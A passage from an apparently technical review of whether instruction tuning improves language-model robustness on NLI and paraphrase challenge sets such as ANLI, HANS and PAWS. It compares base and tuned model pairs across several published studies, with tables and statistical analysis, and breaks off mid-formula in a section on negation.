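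WinoGrande is the exception, with a zero-shot score that fell by one point, less than the typical variation between templates (a standard deviation of 2.5 points). Wei and colleagues also found no gain on most tests that a model can answer by finishing a sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and reference-resolution tests. They argue that a base model can already continue a sentence, so an instruction adds nothing. If that is right, much of the gain on NLI comes from telling the model what the task is, and a base model could get some of the same benefit from a better prompt.

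### The gap between ordinary and adversarial data

If instruction tuning made a model more robust, accuracy on challenge data should catch up with accuracy on ordinary data. The few-shot columns seem to show the opposite. Taking MNLI as the ordinary test and round one of ANLI as the challenge,

$$G_{\text{base}} = 43.7 - 39.0 = 4.7, \qquad G_{\text{FLAN}} = 60.8 - 44.2 = 16.6.$$

FLAN gained 17.1 points on MNLI but only 5.2 on one round of ANLI, so the gap between the two scores more than tripled. The gap between MNLI and each of the other two ANLI rounds also widened. This suggests that instruction tuning mostly taught the model to handle easy NLI items.

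However, the base model's small gap may be a floor effect. It scored only about 10 points above chance on MNLI, and a model that can hardly do the ordinary task has little accuracy to lose on the harder one. One way to allow for this is to ask what share of the accuracy above chance carries over to the challenge set:

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{ANLI}} - 33.3}{A_{\text{MNLI}} - 33.3}.$$

The share $r$ is $5.7/10.4 = 0.55$ for the base model and $10.9/27.5 = 0.40$ for FLAN. It still falls, but much less sharply than the gap grows.

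SNLI is a better ordinary test for this purpose because the base model scored 54.7% on it, well above chance. Paraphrase data allow a similar comparison, with Quora question pairs as the ordinary test (58.9% for the base model and 73.5% for FLAN) and PAWS as the challenge.

| Ordinary test | Challenge test | Base gap | FLAN gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | ANLI, round one | 4.7 | 16.6 | +11.9 |
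| MNLI | ANLI, round two | 6.2 | 19.2 | +13.0 |
| MNLI | ANLI, round three | 3.0 | 18.0 | +15.0 |
| SNLI | ANLI, round one | 15.7 | 18.1 | +2.4 |
| SNLI | ANLI, round two | 17.2 | 20.7 | +3.5 |
| SNLI | ANLI, round three | 14.0 | 19.5 | +5.5 |
| Quora pairs | PAWS | 5.4 | 7.3 | +1.9 |

With SNLI in place of MNLI, most of the widening disappears, and the share $r$ for round one even rises from 0.27 to 0.38. These differences are small enough for sampling error to matter. Rounds one and two have 1,000 test items each, so the difference between two models' scores on either round has a standard error of about 2 points.

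The number of solved examples also differed between tests. FLAN's few-shot prompts held ten examples for MNLI but only six for ANLI, whose passages are longer. Adding examples raised FLAN's MNLI score by almost 10 points and lowered its score on every round of ANLI. Without examples, the gap between MNLI and round one goes from −3.9 to 3.4, a smaller change than in the few-shot columns. (It is hard to believe that the base model really found ANLI easier than MNLI, which is another sign that its MNLI score says little about its ability.)

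So the claim that tuning widened the gap depends on the choice of MNLI. None of these few-shot comparisons shows the gap shrinking, but that is a weaker claim. To settle the matter, an experimenter would need to find a base model that scores about 60% on MNLI without tuning and test it on ANLI.

### Prompts that suit the base model

Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT with GPT-3's prompts, which they did not optimize for their own model. They list no GPT-3 results for MNLI or SNLI, so they presumably had to adapt a prompt from another task. A poor prompt could explain why LaMDA-PT scored 33.3% on SNLI with no examples but 54.7% with a few.

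A larger experiment shows how much this can matter. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, merged eight existing collections of tasks and tuned Meta's 30- and 175-billion-parameter OPT models on about 1,500 of them, with NLI among the categories they held out. They then tested the base and tuned models with three sets of prompts: one prompt per task in the style of the GPT-3 paper, FLAN's templates, and T0's. These are the zero-shot results for the 175-billion-parameter pair on WinoGrande:

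| Prompts | OPT | OPT-IML | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 style | 73.7% | 73.0% | −0.7 |
| FLAN templates | 57.7% | 62.4% | +4.7 |
| T0 templates | 50.1% | 56.6% | +6.5 |

The same two models appear in every row, yet tuning seems to help with every set of prompts except one. Both models do best with the GPT-3 prompt. Iyer and colleagues suggest that, for such tasks, the benefit of tuning is that users need less prompt engineering. That is a kind of robustness, but it differs from resisting the shortcuts that a challenge set targets.

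The NLI results have a related problem. With FLAN's templates and no examples, the two OPT base models got identical scores, to one decimal place, on all seven NLI test sets with three labels. Both scored 33.3% on round one of ANLI, 31.8% on MNLI and 8.9% on the small CommitmentBank test. Models of such different sizes are very unlikely to match this exactly unless both assigned one label to every item. At 175 billion parameters, OPT-IML scored 46.1% on ANLI round one, 12.8 points above the base model, but some of that gain must come from learning to use all the labels.

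Even with five examples and FLAN's templates, the larger OPT base model scored only 33.5% on MNLI and 34.0% on round one of ANLI. OPT-IML scored 64.4% and 48.0%. The gap between the two tests grew from about zero to 16.4 points, but a wider gap was almost inevitable because the base model was at chance on both.

LaMDA-PT's zero-shot ANLI scores of around 39 to 40% are therefore a more useful baseline than OPT's, because a model is less able to improve on them merely by no longer giving the same answer to every example. But there is no way to tell how LaMDA-PT would have scored with its best prompt.

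### How the benefit depends on size

Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned LaMDA-PT models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, to see whether small models benefit too. They held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and factual questions answered from memory, and averaged accuracy over the three. Tuning raised this average at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it at 8 billion and below.

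They suggest that learning roughly 40 tuning tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a larger model had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general, but they did not test this explanation. The averages also mix ANLI with trivia questions and sentence completion, so they do not show what happened on ANLI alone.

T0 seems to contradict this result, because it has only 11 billion parameters and improved a great deal. Sanh, Webson and colleagues, who built T0, tested it and its base model with the same prompts. Average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.6% on the first round of ANLI, from 33.8% to 38.7% on the second, and from 33.8% to 41.3% on the third. They also found that tuning helped a 3-billion-parameter version on held-out tasks overall. They suggest that two differences from FLAN might explain these gains. T0's base model was first trained to fill in missing pieces of text,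 which often works better as pretraining than predicting the next word, and T0's prompts were more varied.

On ANLI, though, the two studies conflict less than their averages suggest. The 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 33.8%, 33.1% and 33.3% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. It had learned something about NLI, since it scored 64.6% on RTE, an older two-label test, but not enough to handle ANLI's adversarial items.

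The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict with *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (Orlanski, 2022), in which T0 scored near chance on ANLI. With prompts designed for ANLI, T0's median accuracy was 37.6%, 34.7% and 34.1% on rounds one, two and three. Orlanski tested only the 3-billion-parameter T0 because he had a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. His results broadly agree with Sanh and colleagues' scores for that model and don't show how the larger one performs. The difference of about 4 points on round one may come from his prompts or from his method of ranking answers, which corrects for answer length.

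Orlanski's results also show that accuracy can be misleading. On two tasks new to T0, one about algebra and one about bargaining, the untuned T5 was more accurate than T0. But T5 gave most items the same few answers, which were common in those datasets. T0 spread its answers more evenly and scored higher on F1, which Orlanski computed so that every label counts equally.

OPT-IML is the best of these studies for separating tuning from scale, because it includes base and tuned models at two sizes. The following figures are averages over the three rounds of ANLI with T0's prompts.

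| Model | Zero-shot | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| OPT 175B | 34.3% | 36.3% |
| OPT-IML 30B | 36.4% | 37.4% |
| OPT-IML 175B | 40.1% | 42.6% |

Without examples in the prompt, the larger base model is no better than the smaller one, and both are close to chance. With five examples, scaling from 30 to 175 billion parameters adds about 3 points to the base model and 5 to the tuned one. Tuning adds about 4 points at the smaller size and 6 at the larger. So scaling and tuning have similar effects here, and each seems to help more when combined with the other. Tuning took far less compute, using 2 billion tokens, about 0.6% of OPT's pretraining budget.

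On 14 standard tasks with GPT-3-style prompts, however, tuning added about 7 points to the zero-shot average at both sizes. The extra benefit for the larger model may be specific to difficult tasks such as ANLI, or to prompts that the base models handled badly.

Iyer and colleagues also report that, without examples, the tuned 30-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter base model on average. It led by 48.3% to 46.5% with T0's prompts, by 60.9% to 40.6% with FLAN's, and by 66.3% to 61.4% on the 14 standard tasks. But with up to 32 examples on the standard tasks, the base model led by 69.9% to 64.4%. On ANLI with five examples, the tuned model led by about one point. Tuning therefore looked most like a substitute for scale when the prompt gave the base model the least information about the task.

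T0 has a different weakness. Its gain on ANLI disappeared when the prompt took an unfamiliar form. Iyer and colleagues tested a version of the 11-billion-parameter T0 trained only on prompts for each dataset's original task. With no examples in the prompt, it matched their own 175-billion-parameter tuned model, OPT-IML, scoring 42.1%, 37.9% and 39.7% on the three rounds of ANLI. With five solved examples, it fell to between 33% and 34% on every round. Neither model's training prompts had contained solved examples, but OPT-IML's scores went up when they were added. Iyer and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, since T0 reads the prompt with a separate encoder network and OPT-IML does not.

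Later base models have overtaken FLAN and OPT-IML, but the two remain useful mainly because their developers tested the base and tuned versions side by side and left NLI out of the tuning.

### Contamination in pretraining and tuning

Holding out a task cluster does not help if the base model has already seen the test items in pretraining. Wei and colleagues searched LaMDA-PT's pretraining text for runs of words from the test items and found matches for all but 14 of the 1,000 items in round one of ANLI and all but 21 of the 1,000 in round two. Nearly all the matches were in the premises, the passages that each item asks about, and knowing a premise does not reveal whether a new hypothesis follows from it. Sanh and colleagues found the same pattern in T5's pretraining text, with matches for 337 of 1,000 ANLI premises but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses.

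Contamination through the tuning data is more serious because those data pair the questions with their answers. Sanh and colleagues demonstrated this unintentionally when they trained a second version of T0, called T0+, on T0's mixture plus the datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3. One of these was HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a passage and guessing gives 25%. T0+ scored 86.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 33.6% for T0.

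Poor prompts account for part of that jump, and exposure to HellaSwag's training items doesn't explain all of it, because T0 reached a median of 57.9% when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompt. The remaining 28 points are still far more than any gain on ANLI in these studies. On tests that stayed out of the training mixture, T0+ scored about the same as T0, with 43.5% against 43.6% on round one of ANLI and 62.5% against 59.9% on WinoGrande.

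The mixtures differ in what they contain:

| Tuned model | ANLI in tuning data | MNLI in tuning data | PAWS in tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, copy tested on NLI | no | no | no |
| FLAN, copy tested on PAWS | no | no | no |
| FLAN, copy tested on WinoGrande | yes | yes | yes |
| T0, T0+ and T0++ | no | no | yes |

T0++, a third version trained on still more data, scored 47.1%, 42.2% and 44.1% on the three rounds of ANLI. These scores are close to FLAN's, though T0++ has less than a tenth of the parameters.

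Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on paraphrase tasks and tested it on NLI. This choice is open to dispute, since Wei and colleagues considered the tasks too similar to train on one and test on the other. Sanh and colleagues defend it by arguing that a paraphrase requires entailment in both directions. One of them read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailment pairs that were also paraphrases. They also cite earlier work in which training on Quora paraphrases before RTE lowered accuracy.

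T0's training data has another connection to ANLI, which the T0 paper does not discuss. The data includes three sets of reading questions that people wrote to fool a model, and two of the three target models were BERT and RoBERTa, the same models that ANLI's workers tried to fool. So although T0 was not trained on NLI, it was trained on questions collected in much the same way as ANLI's. Nobody has shown that this helped, but it would be easy to test by repeating T0's instruction tuning without those three sets.

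Iyer and colleagues took more care than most to keep test data out of training. For each pair of a training task and a test task, they counted the items that shared a run of 13 tokens. They examined about 14,000 pairs by hand and removed one of the two tasks wherever training on one could give an unfair advantage on the other. Such checks are necessary because developers build new mixtures from old ones, and the eight collections that went into OPT-IML already overlapped heavily.

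FLAN's full collection contains the training data for ANLI, MNLI, SNLI and PAWS. Wei and colleagues removed the relevant clusters for each test, but a developer who adds the whole collection to a new mixture also adds those datasets. Google did much the same in 2022, when it tuned Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM on about 1,800 tasks to make general-purpose models. Unless someone shows that a particular version left them out, it is safest to assume that ANLI, MNLI and PAWS were in the training data for both models and for any model tuned on a later open mixture that includes the FLAN collection.

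If a model's instruction tuning included ANLI, a good ANLI score is a result of training on the task and should be compared with the scores of other models trained on ANLI. It is weak evidence about whether following instructions makes a model robust. On PAWS, training data alone can account for most of the improvement, as it did for BERT in 2019.

HANS is not among the NLI datasets in FLAN's collection or in T0's mixture, so it is unseen for both. But the tuning data can still affect HANS scores indirectly, because training on MNLI encourages the overlap heuristic and training on PAWS discourages it. A model tuned on PAWS, as T0 was, might rely less on the heuristic because it was trained on examples with reordered words, whether or not its instructions made any difference.

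## Few-shot comparisons of base and tuned pairs on HANS, ANLI and PAWS

Solved examples in the prompt make the comparison fairer to a base model, because they show it the task and the possible answers. Two studies from 2023 compared base and tuned models this way and got conflicting results. Weber and colleagues found tuned models more accurate and more consistent, and recommended them. Mueller, Webson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, found that one tuned model relied on the heuristics that HANS tests much more often than its base model did.

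### LLaMA and Alpaca with two kinds of examples

Weber and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA base models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. They paired each with an Alpaca model of the same size, tuned on the Alpaca instructions. The tuning used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the two models in a pair differ only in the added weights.

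The researchers tested whether prompting a model with examples from ordinary datasets leads it to use those datasets' shortcuts. For NLI, they put MNLI examples in the prompt and tested the models on HANS and ANLI. For paraphrase, they used Quora examples and tested on PAWS. They ran a similar comparison on reading comprehension. They drew new examples for every test item, balanced the labels, used several of FLAN's templates and counted the model's highest-ranked allowed label as its answer. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa models on the same ordinary datasets.

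They rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero, then computed the slope that serves as their measure of robustness. With ordinary scores $x_i$ and challenge scores $y_i$, it is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{\sum_i x_i^2 \,(y_i/x_i)}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

which is an average of the ratios $y_i/x_i$ that gives most weight to the models with the best ordinary scores. On every task, the slopes for prompted models were significantly closer to 1 than those for RoBERTa. Alpaca had a small advantage over LLaMA.

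Weber and colleagues kept the challenge items fixed and varied only whether the examples came from the challenge set or from ordinary data, to rule out harder items as the reason for a slope below 1. LLaMA and Alpaca scored nearly the same with either kind of example. RoBERTa did much worse when its training data contained no challenge items.

So a handful of ordinary examples taught these models few new shortcuts. The experiment is weaker evidence about shortcuts that a model already had from pretraining or instruction tuning, because those would lower its score with either kind of example. The comparison with RoBERTa is also uneven, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge. RoBERTa trained on thousands of items, while the prompts contained about five, and ANLI's workers had written two of the three rounds to fool RoBERTa models.

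The paper also includes an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in accuracy among possible causes. By its figures, model size accounts for about 20% of the variation and instruction tuning for about 3%. If the runs were split evenly between LLaMA and Alpaca, that 3% corresponds to a difference of roughly 3 points in accuracy. The kind of example explains almost nothing (p = 0.72). Most of the variation is left over, presumably because the analysis did not include the test set as a factor. (The paper also lists the type of instruction as significant, with p = 0.024, but the F statistic beside it, 1.34, implies a p-value of about 0.25.)

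### A grid of 1,536 setups on ANLI

In a second experiment, Weber and colleagues tested the same eight models on 600 ANLI items. They varied some factors that should help, such as a larger model, instruction tuning, or five examples instead of two, and others that should make no difference to a robust model, such as writing the examples in a different template from the test question. All the combinations came to 1,536 setups.

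The large models scored from below chance to 67%, depending on the setup. The wording of the test question had the largest effect at every model size. Templates that asked whether a claim was "true, false, or inconclusive", or whether it followed, "yes, no, or maybe", worked well, while one that asked whether it was "guaranteed, possible, or impossible" worked poorly.

That effect was close to guaranteed, though, because the researchers had first tried 15 templates on ANLI with these same models, then kept the two best and the two worst for the grid. They did not select Alpaca for its ANLI scores, so the effects of wording and tuning are not directly comparable.

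Instruction tuning consistently improved accuracy. Adding examples and balancing their labels helped a little, but not significantly. Calibration, which adjusts the label probabilities to offset the preference a model shows on a prompt with no content, lowered accuracy for all but the smallest models. Its effect also depended more on the rest of the setup than the effect of any other choice did. Large models did worse when all the examples in the prompt had the same label, or when the examples came from the Quora paraphrase task.

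Consistency, measured with kappa, rose with model size and was higher for tuned models. High accuracy did not guarantee agreement, since three of the accurate templates, out of 15 templates in total, produced quite different answers from the other accurate ones.

Part of the gain in consistency may be a side effect of accuracy, since kappa here covers only items that at least one run got right. Suppose that both runs have accuracy $a$ and that their errors are unrelated. The runs then agree on a share

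$$p_o = \frac{a^2}{1-(1-a)^2} = \frac{a}{2-a}$$

of those items. If the model uses the three labels equally often, $p_e$ is 1/3, which makes kappa −0.2 for a model that guesses and 0 for a model with 50% accuracy. A model that improved from 33% to 50% would therefore gain 0.2 in kappa even if its runs were as unrelated as before. Tuned and larger models were more accurate on ANLI, so some of their advantage in kappa would have appeared anyway.

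Weber and colleagues concluded that people who want robustness should use tuned models. The evidence supports this for ANLI and Alpaca, but they also point out that ANLI was a difficult test, on which the smaller models did too poorly for their results to be very informative.

### HANS results split by label

Mueller and colleagues tested much larger models on HANS, with eight solved MNLI examples in the prompt. They gave each model a premise, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor," and asked whether it was "definitely true" that the lawyer advised the actor. They tested each model on 300 entailment and 300 non-entailment items, each set split evenly across the three heuristics.

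The clearest checkpoint pair is Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM. Three of the study's six OpenAI models allow a similar comparison. Code-davinci-002 is a base model pretrained on text and code. Text-davinci-002 is a version tuned on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, and text-davinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. The relationships among the OpenAI models are less certain because their documentation is incomplete.

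| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (base) | 98% | 60% | 79.0% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 69.5% |
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 92% | 81% | 86.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72% | 91% | 81.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 97% | 70% | 83.5% |

All three tuned models have a lower average than their base model. The largest change is in PaLM's non-entailment accuracy, which fell by 21 points after tuning. With 300 items, the standard error of that difference is

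$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{300} + \frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{300}} \approx 0.040,$$

or 4 points. The drop is more than five times as large, so it is not noise from the choice of items.

This calculation treats the items as independent, although all the non-entailment items in HANS are built from only 15 sentence patterns. A few odd patterns could produce a large drop, but accuracy fell by a similar amount for all three heuristics: from 97% to 78% for lexical overlap, from 57% to 36% for subsequences, and from 27% to 3% for constituents, where Flan-PaLM labeled almost every item an entailment.

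The evidence that the OpenAI models have lower averages is weaker. The 5-point deficit of text-davinci-002 is about two and a half standard errors, and the 3-point deficit of text-davinci-003 is about one and a half.

### Preferred answers and discrimination

A model can lose accuracy on non-entailment items in two ways. It may get worse at telling the two kinds of item apart, or it may become readier to answer "entailment" whatever the item. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate these two things in human judgments, imagines that the model gives every item a score and answers "entailment" when the score passes a threshold. If the scores for both kinds of item follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

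$$d' = z(A_{\text{ent}}) + z(A_{\text{non}}),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the threshold changes both accuracies but leaves $d'$ alone.

Mueller and colleagues give the scores for each heuristic, from which the exact item counts follow. PaLM got 293 of 300 entailment items and 181 of 300 non-entailment items right, so $d' = 1.99 + 0.26 = 2.25$. Flan-PaLM got 299 and 117, so $d' = 2.71 - 0.28 = 2.43$. The same calculation for all five models, assuming that every wrong answer was the other label, gives:

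| Model | Share of "entailment" answers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (base) | 69% | 2.3 |
| Flan-PaLM | 80% | 2.4 |
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 56% | 2.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 41% | 1.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 64% | 2.5 |

An unbiased model would answer "entailment" half the time. Tuning moved PaLM further from that rate but hardly changed $d'$, so the 10-point loss in average accuracy is about what a shift in the threshold alone would produce.

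Text-davinci-002, by contrast, is 10 points more accurate than its base model on non-entailment items but 20 points less accurate on entailment items, and its $d'$ is lower. None of the tuned models is clearly better than its base model at telling the two kinds of item apart.

These values of $d'$ are rough. Flan-PaLM's value of 2.4 depends on a single missed entailment item, and with five misses it would be 1.8. The assumption about normal curves may also be wrong. A better test would record the probabilities of both labels and try every threshold, much as Smith and colleagues adjusted MT-NLG's threshold on HANS.

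### Training on human preferences

Mueller and colleagues also warn that training on human preferences may harm generalization. Their evidence comes mainly from two grammar tasks. In one, the model turns a statement into a question. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks," it should move "haven't" to the front, but a model that relies on word position moves "have", the first auxiliary verb. The examples in the prompt fit both rules, so only the test sentences show which one the model follows.

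Text-davinci-003 did at least as well as the other GPT-3.5 models on sentences where both rules work, but on sentences where only the grammatical rule works, it did worse than models tuned on demonstrations. Mueller and colleagues call the finding preliminary and ask for controlled experiments that add and remove preference training.

The HANS results add little evidence that tuning improves robustness. Text-davinci-003 scored 21 points lower than text-davinci-002 on non-entailment items but 25 points higher on entailment items. Its average is slightly better, so on this dataset preference training seems to have shifted the model toward answering "entailment" more than it improved the model's handling of grammar.

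### Mistral and Zephyr on all three challenge sets

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, tested Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B with eight examples in the prompt. To make Zephyr, its developers trained Mistral's base model on model-written conversations and model-judged preferences. If He and colleagues used that base model, the two models are a base and tuned pair. The ANLI score is the average over its three rounds.

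| Test | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary) | 59.8% | 67.1% | +7.3 |
| HANS | 54.0% | 71.0% | +17.0 |
| ANLI | 39.8% | 47.1% | +7.3 |
| Quora pairs (ordinary) | 69.9% | 76.9% | +7.0 |
| PAWS | 68.3% | 57.7% | −10.6 |

Zephyr gained more on HANS than on SNLI, which closed the gap between ordinary and challenge data. It gained exactly as much on ANLI as on SNLI, so that gap stayed at 20 points. It got worse on PAWS, where the gap grew from 2 points to 19.

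The PAWS result may reflect which answer each model favors more than its sensitivity to word order. Always answering "not a paraphrase" scores about 69% on the Quora half of PAWS, almost exactly Mistral's score. If Mistral mostly answered "no" and Zephyr answered "yes" more often, they would produce these scores even if neither used word order. Accuracy for each label would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only overall accuracy. The HANS gain is harder to explain this way because the two labels are equally common there, although a badly placed decision threshold could also have lowered Mistral's score to 54%.

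### Why the studies disagree

The tuning data are one likely reason. Alpaca's instructions are mostly general requests, which are unlikely to teach a model NLI shortcuts. Flan-PaLM's data probably included MNLI, so the model may have learned the overlap heuristic there, as BERT did. The data probably also included PAWS, which should have weakened the heuristic, yet Flan-PaLM's accuracy on the lexical overlap items fell by 19 points. Tuning may also have strengthened the model's existing associations between words and labels, which experiments with flipped labels test more directly.

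The prompts and scoring also differed. Weber and colleagues used several templates and ranked the allowed labels, while Mueller and colleagues had the models generate answers to one question format on HANS. Format alone can change accuracy a lot. A model that interprets the words "definitely true" strictly might answer "no" more often, which could explain some of text-davinci-002's errors on entailment items.

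The main difficulty in interpreting Weber and colleagues' NLI slopes is that each combines HANS with ANLI and four model sizes, and the underlying scores combine the labels. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 have similar averages, 81.5% and 83.5%, but 85 of the first model's 113 errors were on entailment items, while 90 of the second model's 98 were on non-entailment items. Alpaca could have shifted towards one answer on HANS in the same way without this showing in the slope.

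The two sets of results are compatible. Alpaca was more accurate and more consistent than LLaMA overall, while Flan-PaLM was more likely than PaLM to predict entailment where there was none. The recommendation to use tuned models holds for the kind of tuning that Weber and colleagues tested, but it cannot safely be extended to a model whose instruction data contain a biased version of the test task.

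### Asking for an explanation first

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Mueller and colleagues wrote examples that named the subject, verb and object of each sentence, expecting that attention to grammar might help. These examples mostly made the models rely more on the heuristics.

| Model | Non-entailment, direct answer | Non-entailment, with reasoning |
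|---|---|---|
| PaLM (base) | 60% | 55% |
| Flan-PaLM | 39% | 46% |
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 81% | 59% |
| text-davinci-002 | 91% | 57% |
| text-davinci-003 | 70% | 48% |
| text-davinci-001 | 82% | 2% |

Text-davinci-001, an older tuned version of GPT-3, also rose from 56% to 99% on entailment items, so it labeled nearly every item as entailment. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 8% on entailment and 9% on non-entailment, which no heuristic can explain. It probably failed to give usable answers. Only Flan-PaLM and CodeLlama, a tuned model specialized in programming, improved on non-entailment items.

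Prompting for reasoning also removed most of the differences between base and tuned models, including any effect of tuning on which answer they preferred. Code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 both scored 97% on entailment items and were within 2 points of each other on the rest.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, reached the opposite conclusion about chain-of-thought prompting. Their test collection, the Shortcut Suite, includes 3,000 HANS items for each heuristic. Asking Llama 2 Chat 13B to think step by step raised its accuracy on constituent non-entailment items from 1% to 42%. GPT-4 improved from 80% to 94% on the same items but fell from 74% to 61% on the subsequence ones.

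Differences in the form of the reasoning probably explain much of this conflict. Yuan and colleagues let the models analyze the sentences freely, while Mueller and colleagues made them fill in grammatical roles. In one of the published examples, the model gets the roles wrong and then answers incorrectly.

The results of He and colleagues also suggest that the quality of the explanations matters. Adding human-written explanations to the solved examples lowered HANS accuracy for four of their five models. Adding explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few human-written ones raised it for all five. Zephyr's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 64.3% with the human explanations and rose to 77.4% with ChatGPT's. With the human explanations in the prompt, Zephyr often just repeated the test sentences as its reasoning.

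### Size among tuned models

Yuan and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 Chat on the Shortcut Suite, so their results also allow a comparison of tuned models by size. Meta tuned these models on instructions and human preferences. The HANS figures below are averages over the three heuristics.

| Prompt and model size | MNLI | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
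| No examples, 7B | 42.1% | 70.1% | 37.3% | 53.7% |
| No examples, 13B | 54.3% | 98.2% | 16.3% | 57.3% |
| No examples, 70B | 57.7% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| Three examples, 7B | 40.2% | 58.6% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Three examples, 13B | 59.1% | 92.4% | 24.3% | 58.4% |
| Three examples, 70B | 57.8% | 99.8% | 2.8% | 51.3% |
| Three examples with reasoning, 7B | 43.8% | 70.9% | 38.2% | 54.6% |
| Three examples with reasoning, 13B | 60.6% | 65.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
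| Three examples with reasoning, 70B | 70.9% | 75.0% | 52.9% | 64.0% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless the prompt asks for reasoning. Accuracy on non-entailment cases supports this when the prompt includes three examples. With no examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model does worst on these cases and the largest model does best. Average accuracy hardly changes with size in either setting. Unless the prompt asks for reasoning, all three sizes score close to chance (50%) and differ mostly in which answer they give more often.

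With three examples, the 70-billion-parameter model appears to rely on the overlap heuristic. It labeled nearly every HANS item "entailment" but used other labels on the ordinary sentences in MNLI. It scored 57.8% on MNLI, compared with the 33% it would have scored by always predicting "entailment".

The examples may be partly responsible. Yuan and colleagues drew three MNLI items at random, so the labels need not have been balanced, and Weber and colleagues had found that large models perform worse when the examples share one label. A further test with GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests that the source of the examples can also matter a lot. Averaged over the heuristics, its non-entailment accuracy was 61% with no examples, 24% with MNLI examples and 61% with examples from the challenge sets. Its average accuracy over both labels was 63%, 59% and 72% in the same three conditions. LLaMA and Alpaca's results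 barely depended on where their examples came from, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures suggest that this may not hold for other models or for unbalanced prompts.

The next generation shows a similar pattern. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama 3 Instruct's zero-shot MNLI accuracy from 62% to 75%. Its average on HANS stayed at about 71%, because a gain on entailment items cancelled a loss on non-entailment items. On PAWS, the three Llama 2 Chat models scored 49.5%, 50.0% and 52.0%, though the two larger models scored at least 10 points higher than the smallest on ordinary Quora pairs.

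He et al. tested Llama 2 at the same three sizes with eight examples and found a more regular benefit from size, with accuracy generally rising as the models got larger. Their models may have been base versions.

In Mueller and colleagues' study, the Llama 2 base model with 70 billion parameters scored 94% on entailment and 68% on non-entailment, using a prompt with eight examples and a yes-or-no question. The chat version scored 99.8% and 2.8% in the Shortcut Suite, where the prompt had three examples and three labels. The difference is in the same direction as PaLM's, but because the prompts also differed, there is no way to tell how much of it comes from tuning.

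### Newer tuned models

Later tuned models do far better on HANS. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) tested GPT-4o with eight examples. Its accuracy was 88% on HANS, close to its 91% on SNLI, and 71%, 61% and 62% on the three rounds of ANLI. On PAWS its accuracy was 65%, compared with 84% on ordinary Quora pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored nearly the same as GPT-4o on both HANS and PAWS.

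Honda and Oka then had the models write an argument for every possible label before choosing one. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 77% on the first round of ANLI and 71% on PAWS, whereas explaining only one label had slightly lowered its PAWS score. Accuracy on HANS barely changed. The gains are consistent with the idea that a single line of reasoning can reinforce a model's existing bias toward one answer.

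Size still matters for small models. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B IT, a tuned Google model with 1 billion parameters, scored 52.3% on HANS with solved examples in the prompt. The researchers identified attention heads (components that pass information between words) that help the model connect a displaced phrase to its place in the sentence, and increased their output by 50%. Accuracy rose to 54.9%, still barely above chance. Neither this experiment nor Honda and Oka's included the base versions of the models, so the scores don't separate the effects of tuning and pretraining.

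## Paired tests on negation

Adding "not" to a sentence usually reverses the right answer and leaves almost every other word unchanged. "Ibuprofen is a kind of medicine" is true and "Ibuprofen is not a kind of medicine" is false, but a model that relies on the words "ibuprofen" and "medicine" will give both the same answer. A paired test gives the model both versions. Where the right answers are opposites, a model that always gives the same answer gets exactly half of them right, so the label preferences that complicated the HANS results are easier to spot.

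In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested language models on negation and concluded that instruction tuning matters far more than scale. But their main comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning, and more recent comparisons of base and tuned models have had mixed results.

### Small base models on negated facts and negated NLI

Truong and colleagues began with base models: GPT-Neo, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and OPT models of similar sizes, which followed the same trends. One test had the models complete 3,360 negated facts, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of". Each fact came with a list $W$ of wrong completions, here "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine". The error measure is the weighted hit rate,

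$$\text{WHR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,[w_i \in W]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i},$$

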